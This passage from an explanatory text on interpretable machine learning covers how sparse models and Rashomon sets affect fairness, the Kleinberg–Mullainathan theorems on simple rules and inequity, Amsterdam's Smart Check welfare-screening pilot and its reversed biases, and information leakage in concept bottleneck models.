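The sparse model passes the test for forbidden inputs, and the dense model fails it. But the effect of sex is visible only in the dense model, and even the sparse model's developer may not know about it.

### Which groups lose accuracy

Chang and colleagues also compared the two models' cross-entropy losses for each group. This loss penalises a model for giving a low probability to what actually happened, so lower is better.

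| Data | Group | People | Dense model | Sparse model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Everyone | 6,172 | 0.586 | 0.589 | +0.49% |
| COMPAS | Black | 3,175 | 0.591 | 0.595 | +0.72% |
| COMPAS | White | 2,103 | 0.590 | 0.590 | −0.02% |
| COMPAS | Other | 343 | 0.542 | 0.550 | +1.45% |
| COMPAS | Asian | 31 | 0.470 | 0.500 | +6.48% |
| COMPAS | Native American | 11 | 0.571 | 0.558 | −2.26% |
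| COMPAS | Men | 4,997 | 0.591 | 0.594 | +0.41% |
| COMPAS | Women | 1,175 | 0.564 | 0.569 | +0.82% |
| Adult | Everyone | 32,561 | 0.265 | 0.279 | +5.27% |
| Adult | White | 27,816 | 0.277 | 0.291 | +5.17% |
| Adult | Black | 3,124 | 0.163 | 0.171 | +5.37% |
| Adult | Asian or Pacific | 1,039 | 0.309 | 0.326 | +5.61% |
| Adult | Native American | 311 | 0.204 | 0.219 | +7.13% |
| Adult | Other | 271 | 0.137 | 0.164 | +19.05% |
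| Adult | Men | 21,790 | 0.321 | 0.336 | +4.78% |
| Adult | Women | 10,771 | 0.152 | 0.163 | +7.39% |

The largest changes in the COMPAS results are the least reliable because they come from only 31 Asian and 11 Native American defendants. A few unusual cases could produce changes of this size in either direction, and the results for the two groups did move in opposite directions. Among the larger groups, the sparse model did worse for Black defendants than for White defendants, and worse for women than for men, but these differences are all under 1%.

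The Adult groups are bigger, and the smallest of them were harmed most. But the sparse Adult model's overall loss was also 5.27% worse. Its AUC hardly fell because AUC depends only on how a model ranks people, while the loss depends on the probabilities it assigns. Some of the harm to small groups may therefore come from using a somewhat worse model, whether or not it is sparse.

A second experiment is cleaner because it changes one feature at a time. Chang and colleagues removed race from the dense model and refitted it. On the Adult data, this raised the loss by 0.15% overall and 0.02% for White people, but by 5.61% for Native Americans. Removing sex instead raised the loss by 5.78% for women and 1.54% for men.

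A sparse method that picks features by how much they reduce the overall error tends to drop features that matter only to a small group. The sparse COMPAS model's extra loss for the 31 Asian defendants was 0.03 each. Averaged over all 6,172 defendants, that is about 0.00015, or 0.03% of the total loss, so keeping a feature that matters only to those 31 people would barely reduce the overall error.

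Sparse models can also fail to show errors in data about relevant features. On intensive-care records, the dense model's graph for systolic blood pressure showed the risk of death dipping near 175, 200 and 225. Doctors probably treat patients more aggressively above those thresholds, so the dips are dangerous for the same reason as the asthma graph. FLAM, a method that penalises jumps and so draws flatter graphs, did not show the dips.

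But sparsity doesn't always make the graphs less faithful. In another test, Chang and colleagues kept the real features of six datasets but generated new labels from additive models whose graphs they knew. They checked how well each method recovered those graphs and scored its worst result from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The sparse boosting method averaged 22.8 and the dense one 38.1, which fits their argument. But FLAM, which was nearly as sparse as the sparse boosting method, had the highest average, 53.8.

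### How far equally accurate models can disagree

The statistician Leo Breiman called this situation the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set, which came up in Rudin's argument for readable models, makes the idea precise. For a kind of model H, it is

R = {h in H : L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε},

where L(h) is the share of the training cases that model h gets wrong, h* is the best model of that kind, and ε is the margin of error that we are willing to accept.

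Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, prove a limit on how much any model in the set can disagree with the best one:

share of people who get different predictions ≤ 2L(h*) + ε.

When two yes-or-no classifiers disagree about someone, one of them must be wrong, so their rate of disagreement can't exceed the sum of their error rates. If the best model misclassifies 10% of people, an equally accurate rival can disagree with it on at most 20%. If the best model misclassifies 25%, the limit is 50%. Two models reach the limit only if they never misclassify the same person.

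Even very short models can be equally accurate but wrong about different people. Marx and colleagues describe 100 people with two yes-or-no features, 25 people for each combination of answers. The label is positive for everyone who has exactly one of the two features. No points table can fit this pattern perfectly, but four different tables each get 75 people right, and each is wrong about a different 25. Any two of the tables therefore disagree about 50 people. Everyone gets a wrong prediction from exactly one of the four tables, so the choice of table determines which 25 people are misclassified.

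The disagreement is smaller in real data but still large. On the COMPAS data, Marx and colleagues found a linear model that was 1% less accurate than the best one and gave a different prediction for more than 17% of people. They also found that 44% of people would get a different prediction from at least one model within that margin.

Models in the set can also make identical predictions for different reasons. If two features nearly always agree in the data, one table may use the first and another the second. A lender that refuses a loan would give the applicant a different reason depending on which table it had picked, and each reason would accurately describe the table it came from.

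### The fairest and least fair tables of equal accuracy

Langlade and colleagues, whose credit table with a row for women appeared earlier, developed a way to find the extremes of a Rashomon set without listing its members. For scoring systems it works like this:

1. Find the lowest training error that any scoring system can achieve.
2. Set a maximum error slightly above this, and a maximum number α of non-zero weights.
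3. Among all the systems within both limits, find the one with the lowest value of the men's rate of positive predictions minus the women's.
4. Repeat the search for the highest value.

An optimisation program searches for the full range and proves that no system within the limits falls outside it. Earlier methods tend to understate the range because they replace the count of errors with a smoother quantity that is easier to minimise.

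A "1%" margin here means 1% of the difference between the best model's error and the error from always predicting the most common outcome. If those errors are 15% and 25%, a 1% margin allows an error of up to 15.1%. Langlade and colleagues used samples of 500 people, and 0.1% of 500 is half a person, so in this case a rival model could make no more mistakes than the best one.

On the credit card data, where a positive prediction means default, they found these ranges. Each figure is the gap between the sexes in how often a system predicted default, in percentage points, averaged over five samples.

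| Most non-zero weights | Margin | Least favourable to women | Least favourable to men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1% | Women by 16.0 | Men by 5.9 |
| 15 | 5% | Women by 18.5 | Men by 7.7 |
| 15 | 10% | Women by 21.5 | Men by 12.0 |
| 15 | 20% | Women by 23.6 | Men by 13.7 |
| 9 | 1% | No such system | No such system |
| 9 | 5% | Women by 9.8 | Women by 1.7 |
| 9 | 10% | Women by 12.4 | Women by 0.9 |
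| 9 | 20% | Women by 17.6 | Men by 5.3 |

With up to 15 weights and a 1% margin, a lender could choose between two tables with nearly equal training accuracy, one that predicted default much more often for women and one that predicted it somewhat more often for men.

Limiting the table to nine weights removes many of these options. At the 5% and 10% margins, even the table that was best for women predicted default for them slightly more often, on average. Langlade and colleagues overstate this result when they conclude that a gap against women is "certifiably inevitable" under these limits. The average gap of 0.9 points has a standard deviation of about 11 points, so at least one of the five samples must have allowed a table that predicted default more often for men.

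The effect of sparsity was clearer on the other datasets. In the averaged results for the Adult data with a 20% margin, systems with fewer than 20 non-zero weights always predicted high incomes more often for men. On the COMPAS data with the same margin, systems with five weights predicted reoffending at a rate at least 18.7 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for everyone else. The accuracy requirement also limited how sparse a system could be, since no COMPAS system within the 1% margin had fewer than 14 weights.

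Whether sparsity hurts a group also depends on how we measure harm. On the Adult data, Langlade and colleagues could always find a system that correctly identified a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men, even when every system predicted high incomes more often for men.

They also tried decision diagrams, a more flexible kind of model that sends each person through a series of tests, like a decision tree whose branches can rejoin. On the credit data, diagrams with up to four tests had gaps ranging from 27.2 points against women to 18.1 points against men within the 1% margin. A gap that is unavoidable in a points table may therefore be avoidable in another model. An employer that defends a disparity as a business necessity should have to explain why it needed a points table. These diagrams are harder to read, though, because each test is a weighted sum of many features.

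Some of this freedom comes from the small samples. When Langlade and colleagues used 4,000 COMPAS records, the ranges narrowed, and every scoring system within the 20% margin correctly flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of other reoffenders. All of these gaps were measured on the training data, so a table from one end of a range might have a less extreme gap on new applicants.

### What we can infer from one published model

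A published model proves that the features on its list are enough to reach its accuracy. For example, the two-rule list for predicting rearrest shows that matching the accuracy of COMPAS on the Broward County data doesn't require knowing a defendant's sex.

A short list of features doesn't prove that an accurate model needs them. The credit table predicted default 4.6 points more often for women than for men. It has seven non-zero weights, counting the starting total, and falls within the 20% margin. The ranges above suggest that tables of similar length and accuracy can have a gap almost four times as large, or one in the other direction. A lender therefore couldn't use this table as evidence that women are riskier borrowers or that an accurate table must include sex.

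A published error rate does limit how much rival models can differ. Two models that each misclassify 2% of people can disagree on at most 4% of them, and two that each misclassify 20% can disagree on up to 40%. Even the 4% limit does little to protect small groups, since the models could disagree on every member of a group that makes up 4% of applicants.

Rashomon sets weaken the inference from "the model ignores race" to "race makes no difference here". The proof that a missing feature can't affect the decision still holds, because it concerns only the model in use. A developer who wanted to look fair could also search the set for the model with the most innocuous list of features, and everything it published about that model would be true. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) proposes measuring a variable's importance across a class of good models instead of in a single one,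 which would make such selection easier to detect.

### Why dropping a feature can make group membership useful

Leaving out a relevant feature can also give a decision-maker a new reason to discriminate. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove this in general in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, but a small example shows the idea.

Suppose an applicant is qualified for a job exactly when two features, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. There are 200 applicants with x₁ = 1, half from an advantaged group A and half from a disadvantaged group D. Of these, 75 people in group A and 25 in group D also have x₂ = 1. An employer who knows both features can tell who is qualified without knowing anyone's group.

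Now the employer drops x₂ to make the rule simpler. Everyone with x₁ = 1 looks the same and has a 50% chance of being qualified. Group membership has become informative, since the chance is 75% in group A and 25% in group D. If the employer has 100 jobs to fill from these 200 people, it could use any of four rules:

| Rule | Qualified people hired | People hired from group D |
|---|---|---|
| Use x₁ only, and pick at random | 50 | 50 |
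| Use x₁ and prefer group A | 75 | 0 |
| Use x₁ and x₂ | 100 | 25 |
| Hire those in group D with x₂ = 1, then pick at random | 57 | 57 |

An employer who has dropped x₂ and cares only about hiring qualified people will want to move from the first rule to the second. Kleinberg and Mullainathan mention a possible real case. A large field experiment found that racial gaps in callbacks grew after some US localities stopped employers from asking applicants about criminal records. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see the record used race to guess at it.

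Limiting the model to one feature can favor group membership even more strongly. Suppose three features matter and an applicant needs any two of them. People in group A have a 90% chance of having each feature, and people in group D have a 10% chance. If the employer hires everyone with the first feature, 91.0% of them will be qualified. If it hires everyone in group A, 97.2% will be. The most accurate one-row table therefore uses group membership, even though membership has no effect on whether anyone is qualified. If a developer had removed group membership from the data, a fitting method might pick a close proxy for a similar reason.

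Another possible explanation for the row for women in the credit table, then, is that it stands in for features the table had no room for.

### The two theorems

Kleinberg and Mullainathan consider a decision-maker who ranks applicants by a score and admits some fraction from the top. The function f(x) gives the true merit of an applicant with features x. They measure a rule by its efficiency, which is the average merit of the people admitted, and its equity, which is the share of them who come from group D. They assume that:

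- Group membership makes no difference to merit once we know x.
- Group D is disadvantaged at every level. Let μ(x, A) be the share of the population that is in group A and has features x, and likewise for D. Whenever f(x) > f(x′), μ(x, A)/μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A)/μ(x′, D).
- No two different sets of applicants have exactly the same average merit by coincidence, apart from people in A and D with identical features.

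A simple rule sorts applicants into cells. Each cell fixes the values of some features and ignores the rest, and everyone in it gets the cell's average merit as a score. At least one cell must mix people of different merit, or the rule wouldn't simplify anything. A short decision tree works this way, as does a lookup table that uses only a few features.

The first theorem is that every simple rule can be strictly improved, meaning that some other rule is at least as efficient and equitable at every admission rate, and more of both at some rate. In the example, the fourth rule improves on the first. The proof works by finding a cell that contains people from group D with above-average merit, or people from group A with below-average merit, and moving some of them into a cell of their own. The hard part is showing that such a move is always possible.

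The second theorem concerns rules that ignore group membership and mix people of different merit. Splitting every mixed cell by group always raises efficiency and lowers equity. This is the move from the first rule in the table to the second. (The example has some ties that the third assumption forbids, but tiny changes to the numbers would remove them.)

*Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Agarwal, 2021) similarly reports that a more complex classifier can always improve on a simple one in both fairness and accuracy.

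### How much the theorems show about real models

In the example, using both features hires 25 people from group D, half as many as the simple rule, so the first theorem doesn't show that using all the features is fairer. The rule that improves both measures looks at x₂ only for group D. An employer that may not use group membership can't improve both here, because group D makes up a quarter of the applicants with x₂ = 1 and three quarters of those with x₂ = 0. Each additional qualified hire therefore lowers the expected number of hires from group D by half a person.

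Kleinberg and Mullainathan allow rules that use group membership, partly because many disadvantages, such as coming from a poor region, aren't legally protected traits. When the group is defined by race or sex, the better rule, which uses group membership, would often be illegal and would fail the no-forbidden-input test.

The improvement can also be tiny. The proof sometimes moves only a very small fraction of the people who share a set of features and leaves the rest in place. Two people with the same features could then get different scores, which would be hard to justify to either of them.

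Both theorems need a stronger assumption about disadvantage than a gap between the groups' average merit. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a population in which group A has a higher average merit than group D (0.182 compared with 0.174), but group D has the higher average both among people with x₁ = 1 and among people with x₁ = 0. If a decision-maker who has dropped x₂ starts using group membership in this population, group D benefits. Kleinberg and Mullainathan don't know the weakest assumption that would be enough.

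The theorems also do not directly cover most of the models in this debate. Scoring systems and additive models add up contributions instead of assigning everyone in a cell its average merit, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether their results extend to linear models. A points table that omits a relevant feature still has the basic problem, since other features may become informative about the missing one.

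The most practical reply is that the theorems compare simple rules with rules based on the true merit of every kind of applicant, which no developer knows. Developers train complex models on limited data with imperfect labels. If police records overstate offending in one neighbourhood, a complex model may reproduce that error in more detail than a simple one would. So although the theorems show that a better rule exists, a developer may be unable to find it.

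*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that, in practice, very sparse models do about as well as black boxes on most tables of data with noisy outcomes. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, see large Rashomon sets as an opportunity because a developer can often choose a fairer model without losing performance. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests a quick way to check for a large set by running many different algorithms on the data and seeing whether they perform about equally well.

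A sparse model can also be fairer than the complex model it would replace. *Learning Optimal Fair Scoring Systems for Multi-Class Classification* (2023) searched for the most accurate scoring systems that kept differences between groups within a limit and used at most 3, 5 or 10 rows for each class. With a reasonable number of rows, the systems had much smaller gaps between groups than a support vector machine, a less readable model, and still classified well. Systems with very few rows could lose considerable accuracy.

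This fits the results of Langlade and colleagues. A limit on length leaves fewer models to choose from, but a developer who searches among them may still find a fairer model than a developer who doesn't search. The search can take a lot of resources, and *SoK* (2023), a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy, reports that the trade-off between fairness and interpretability is complex and depends on the data. It also notes that some methods for making models fairer transform the data in ways that people can't interpret. A developer who used one of these methods could produce a short list of features whose values no applicant would recognise.

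## What happened when Amsterdam screened welfare applications with a transparent model?

Amsterdam tried to make a model fairer without making its features harder to read. From 2019 it developed Smart Check, a transparent model that selected welfare applications for investigation, and in 2023 it used the model on real applicants. The city tested for bias at each stage and gave journalists the model and its code, so we know far more about what went wrong than in most such cases.

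### What the city built

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reviews the application and can send it to investigators, who may request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from a city policy adviser in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted its model, Smart Check, to replace the caseworker's initial review so that the city could investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of investigations.

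Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. The Dutch national government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, a scandal that led it to resign in 2021. The city had also once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, the additive model with one graph per feature. It used 15 features to calculate a score, and flagged an application if the score was above 0.56, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city's entry in the Dutch government's public register, the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, gives categories of input instead of all 15 features:

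- home address
- housing situation
- previous welfare benefits
- assets
- income

The Pulitzer Center describes three of the features more exactly: whether the applicant had applied for or received benefits before, the total value of their assets, and the number of addresses the city had on file for them. The model did not use gender, nationality or age, and the city left out postcodes because they can indicate ethnicity. An earlier design included year of birth, but the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their representatives, objected that this was discriminatory. The City of Amsterdam's project overview says the developers used the council's feedback to remove potentially discriminatory variables.

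### What the model learned from

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, each labeled by whether the case had been worth investigating. The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. If caseworkers had wrongly judged some groups more harshly than others, the model could learn to do the same.

The training cases were also very different from ordinary applications. Lighthouse Reports found that more than 50% of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A high share is expected in records of past investigations, because caseworkers had already picked out those cases as suspicious. But the city planned to use the model on everyone who applied.

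### Four ways to measure the same gap

In May 2022, the city tested the first version of its model on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. That same month, the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) warned that biases often come from models that use sensitive information such as age or gender, but this model had a large gap by nationality without using nationality as an input.

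Lighthouse Reports gives these results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the first version:

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Flagged people, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged people, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
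| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged people, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Three of the measures look worse for non-Dutch applicants, but the false discovery rate looks worse for Dutch applicants because flags on them were more often wrong.

The measures are connected. If p is the share of a group that is worth investigating, then

false positive share = flag rate × false discovery rate = false positive rate × (1 − p).

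We can use this to work out p, which comes to about 60% for the non-Dutch applicants and 47% for the Dutch. The equation also shows why the city had to choose between measures. If p differs between two groups, a model that makes any false positives can't have the same flag rate, false discovery rate and false positive rate for both. (Lighthouse Reports goes further and says that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another. That is too strong, since a model that makes fewer mistakes can narrow several gaps at once.)

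The city chose to equalise the false positive share across groups, reasoning that unnecessary investigations harm people and that each group should bear an equal part of that harm. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency.

With this choice, two groups can have the same false positive share even though applicants who did nothing to merit investigation are wrongly flagged more often in one group than in the other. If the city had brought the share to 15% for both groups, with p unchanged, the model would have wrongly flagged 28% of such applicants in the Dutch group and 37% in the non-Dutch group.

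### Reweighting the training data

To reduce the gap, the city used reweighting, which makes some training cases count for more than others. Suppose the data has 100 Western applicants, 40 of them worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them worth investigating. A common recipe gives these weights:

| Training case | Number | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
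| Western, not worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

In the weighted data, half of each group is worth investigating, so the model gains less by treating features common among non-Western applicants as reasons to investigate. Amsterdam raised and lowered its weights in the same directions.

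The method doesn't alter the features, so the new model was as readable as the old one. But both versions used the same 15 inputs, so a reader could tell them apart only by their graphs. The city also needed each person's nationality to set the weights, although the finished model never used it.

On the test applications, reweighting nearly eliminated the gap in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants, but the gap in false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The first version had also been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and reweighting made that gap larger. Lighthouse Reports found this, as the city's bias analysis hadn't looked at whether applicants had children.

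In internal tests, the new model appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city wrote in its register entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on "almost all sensitive characteristics".

### The live pilot

The city then used Smart Check on incoming applications. Lighthouse Reports reported that this pilot ran from June to August 2023, but according to the city's own overview it started in April. In *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, a legal analysis of Dutch risk profiling, Çapkurt (2025) writes that the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 (26%). A staff member then used a six-question checklist to decide whether each flagged application needed further investigation.

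One of those questions was about the applicant's residence status, which is reasonable to check because it affects whether someone is entitled to welfare. But asking it meant that the procedure as a whole used information closely related to nationality, even though the model didn't.

Several gaps between groups had reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

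Accounts of the model's effectiveness conflict. According to Lighthouse Reports, the pilot mostly led to more investigations, which were barely more likely to find a problem than those caseworkers had started. The City of Amsterdam says the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. The two may have used different comparisons. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the manual process during the pilot, which would leave only caseworkers' earlier results for comparison.

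Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he was ending the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

### Why the gaps may have reversed

The first version flagged 35% of Dutch applicants and 53% of non-Dutch applicants, so the permitted features must have carried some information about nationality. This difference doesn't tell us whether any feature was an unfair proxy. For example, recent migrants may have more addresses on file, but a high number of addresses may also be a real sign of errors in an application. To find out, an auditor would need each applicant's features and nationality.

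Proxies can't explain the reversal by themselves, because the inputs stayed the same. Reweighting can't either, because the reweighted model had nearly equal false positive shares on the earlier applications but unequal ones in the pilot. Assuming the city kept the same threshold, something other than the model must have changed. The applicants were different, and investigators may also have judged them differently. For instance, if investigators had become quicker to clear Dutch applicants, more of the flags on Dutch applicants would have counted as mistakes.

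Chance might also explain the gap between women and men. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22% gap would mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. A model that treated both sexes alike would still produce a gap at least that large in about one pilot in eight. The gap by nationality may be harder to attribute to chance, since Lighthouse Reports describes it as substantial.

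The threshold probably explains much of the excess flagging. Suppose the scores were accurate probabilities for the training data, and that half of those cases were worth investigating. If only 7% of new applications are worth investigating and nothing else has changed, the odds for someone with a score of 0.56 become

(0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.096,

which is a probability of about 9%. To flag only people with a 56% chance of being worth investigating, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. The 7% figure is itself only the share that caseworkers flagged, so this is a rough guide. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low and says that the city could easily have raised it, but it finds the reversed bias harder to explain. The city could have checked whether a higher threshold would have narrowed the gaps, because it had already reviewed everyone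 who would still have been flagged.

The hardest possibility to test is that the groups' error rates differed in the data because of how caseworkers chose whom to investigate. The city found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women, the opposite of the first model's bias. The model could still have learned its bias from their choices. Suppose that Dutch and non-Dutch applicants are equally numerous, that 60 in each group have made serious errors, and that caseworkers find all of them by investigating 128 Dutch people and 100 non-Dutch people. The error rate among those investigated is then 47% for the Dutch and 60% for the non-Dutch, although both groups make errors equally often. A model trained on these cases would learn to associate features common among non-Dutch people with errors, because caseworkers had investigated more Dutch people who hadn't made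 any.

Nobody has shown that caseworkers created the difference between the groups in Amsterdam. Determining whether they did, or whether the difference was real, would require investigating a random sample of applications regardless of score. The sample would also show how many errors the model missed among the people it didn't flag.

### What people learned from reading the model

The model's readability helped people check and challenge it. Anyone with the model could confirm that it didn't use gender or nationality. The Participation Council could object to year of birth because the city had explained which variables it planned to use. Journalists could enter an invented applicant's details and see how the model scored them. During the pilot, reviewers had a checklist for judging whether the three data points that mattered most gave a clear sign that something was wrong, so they could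 disagree with a flag for a specific reason.

Applicants may have benefited less from the model's transparency. The city told them about the algorithm on the application form and let them opt out, but nobody did. Çapkurt finds it unclear whether the city told people why the model had flagged them.

None of this would have revealed the gaps, the reversal or the excess flagging. Finding them required data on personal characteristics, which the city had deliberately kept out of the model, and the results of investigations.

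Outsiders also had to rely on the city for those results. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their code to officials, who ran it and returned totals. The city could have altered the numbers, but Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of this, and its results largely matched the city's internal reports. However, the city couldn't recreate its original split between training and test data. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding error, though they supported the same conclusions.

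The totals also covered only one characteristic at a time, such as gender or citizenship. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model could look fair to migrants overall and still be unfair to migrant women. Separate totals for migrants and for women can't rule this out.

### Whether the city was right to stop

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, accepted that the city couldn't be certain the model wasn't discriminating, but he wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it. Çapkurt criticises the city for requiring certainty, arguing that nobody can completely rule out bias. In Çapkurt's view, the city should have decided how much bias was acceptable and how to minimise the kinds it didn't want.

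Better results would not have satisfied other critics. The Participation Council had called for an end to the project in March 2022, before the first bias test. It argued that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. De Zwart advised the city to stop because the model risked automating unequal treatment and the city hadn't shown that the model was useful enough to justify that risk. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that risk profiling by governments has systematically led to human rights violations in policing, welfare and migration. Van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International*, reports that the organisation wants a ban and wants public bodies to stop using such systems in the meantime.

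After the pilot stopped, applications went back to the caseworkers, whose decisions the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch people. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that returning to that process was also a decision. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare system, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

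## Do a model's named concepts carry only what their names say?

Each of Smart Check's inputs had a name and a recorded value, so a reviewer could look at an applicant's assets and judge whether they mattered. An X-ray is a grid of brightness values with no such names, but Ceccon and colleagues found that those values can reveal a patient's sex.

A concept bottleneck model is meant to supply named features where the raw data has none. One network predicts a set of named concepts from the data, and a second model, usually simpler, makes the decision from those predictions.

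### How the design works

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) uses knee X-rays as an example. The first network, g, turns an X-ray x into scores for concepts such as "bone spurs". The final layer, f, turns those scores into a grade for arthritis severity, so the prediction is f(g(x)). The final layer is often linear, and if the developer also makes it sparse, people can read it like a scoring system. A radiologist who sees no bone spurs in the image can correct the bone-spur score and get a new grade.

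The design also works for text. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) describes "typed decision models". These put the same list of questions to a language model for every case, and a separate rule then decides the case from its replies. A lender could use such a model to read bank statements, with questions such as "Does this person have a regular income?"

Developers can train the two parts in three ways:

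- *Independently:* g learns from concept labels, and f learns from the true concepts.
- *Sequentially:* g learns first, and f then learns from g's scores.
- *Jointly:* both learn at once, and training minimises a weighted sum of the errors on the concepts and on the final label.

If each score measured only the concept it is named for, reading the final layer would prove a great deal about what evidence the classifier relies on. For example, sex isn't one of the concepts for knee X-rays, so it could then affect the grade only through a real difference in a concept such as bone spurs.

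### How a score can carry extra information

Most concept scores are numbers between 0 and 1, not plain answers of yes or no. Suppose a model gives 200 knees these scores for "bone spurs":

| Bone spurs | Arthritis | Knees | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Severe | 80 | 0.83 |
| Yes | Mild | 20 | 0.71 |
| No | Severe | 20 | 0.29 |
| No | Mild | 80 | 0.17 |

Every knee with spurs scores above 0.5 and every knee without them scores below, so a check of the concept's accuracy finds no mistakes. But the scores also separate severe cases from mild ones. A final layer that predicts "severe" above 0.77 gets 90% of the knees right, while the best rule based only on whether a knee has spurs gets 80%. The difference comes from leakage, information that a named concept carries but its name does not cover.

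Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures in bits how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C be the true presence of spurs, Ĉ the score and Y the severity. Half of the knees are severe, so there is one bit to learn about Y. Knowing C provides 0.28 bits, while knowing Ĉ provides the whole bit because each row has a different score. The score therefore leaks 0.72 bits about severity beyond what the true presence of spurs provides.

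Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two kinds of leakage in this way:

Task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

Leakage between concepts: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

The table becomes an example of the second kind if "severe" and "mild" are replaced with "narrowed joint" and "normal joint". The score for spurs then reveals whether the joint is narrowed, and again provides 0.72 bits more information about this than the true presence of spurs would.

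Both definitions compare a score with the true concept, so neither covers information that the true concept itself reveals. If bone spurs were more common in men, an accurate score for spurs would weakly predict sex even with no leakage.

Leakage undermines the reason for naming the concepts. A radiologist who reads "bone spurs: present" for two knees would draw the same conclusion about both, but the final layer may treat their scores of 0.83 and 0.71 differently. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) calls a function interpretable to a person only if the person would get the same results as the function from the same inputs. The final layer would fail that standard if it treated the two knees differently.

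Corrections can also go wrong. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers, so training may encode that information in the tumour-grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade could then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

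### From the first leaks to "never a bottleneck"

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained knee models with one concept each. Predicting the arthritis grade from the true value of a single concept gave a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept, but the jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50. With all ten concepts the error was 0.42, so one score carried nearly as much information about the grade as ten. Models trained independently or sequentially had errors much closer to those from the true concept, which suggested that joint training caused the gap.

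A month later, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that models trained sequentially can leak information too. The experiment used images of handwritten digits and two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct answer for both concepts was always no. Yet a second network, given only the first network's scores for the two concepts, could tell odd digits from even ones with 69% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. A score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no, so it preserves some differences between images on the same side.

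Mahinpei and colleagues also tested a model that lacked a relevant concept. The label was positive when at least two of three independent facts were true, but the model had concepts for only two of them. A network given the true values of those two got 75% of cases right, the maximum possible from that information. Jointly trained models got over 90%, and each of their two concept scores predicted the third fact with an AUC of about 0.75. A patient's sex could enter a medical model in the same way. If sex helps to predict the label and has no concept of its own, joint training rewards the network for encoding it in the other concepts' scores.

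*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model whose score for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team because this helps it predict "male".

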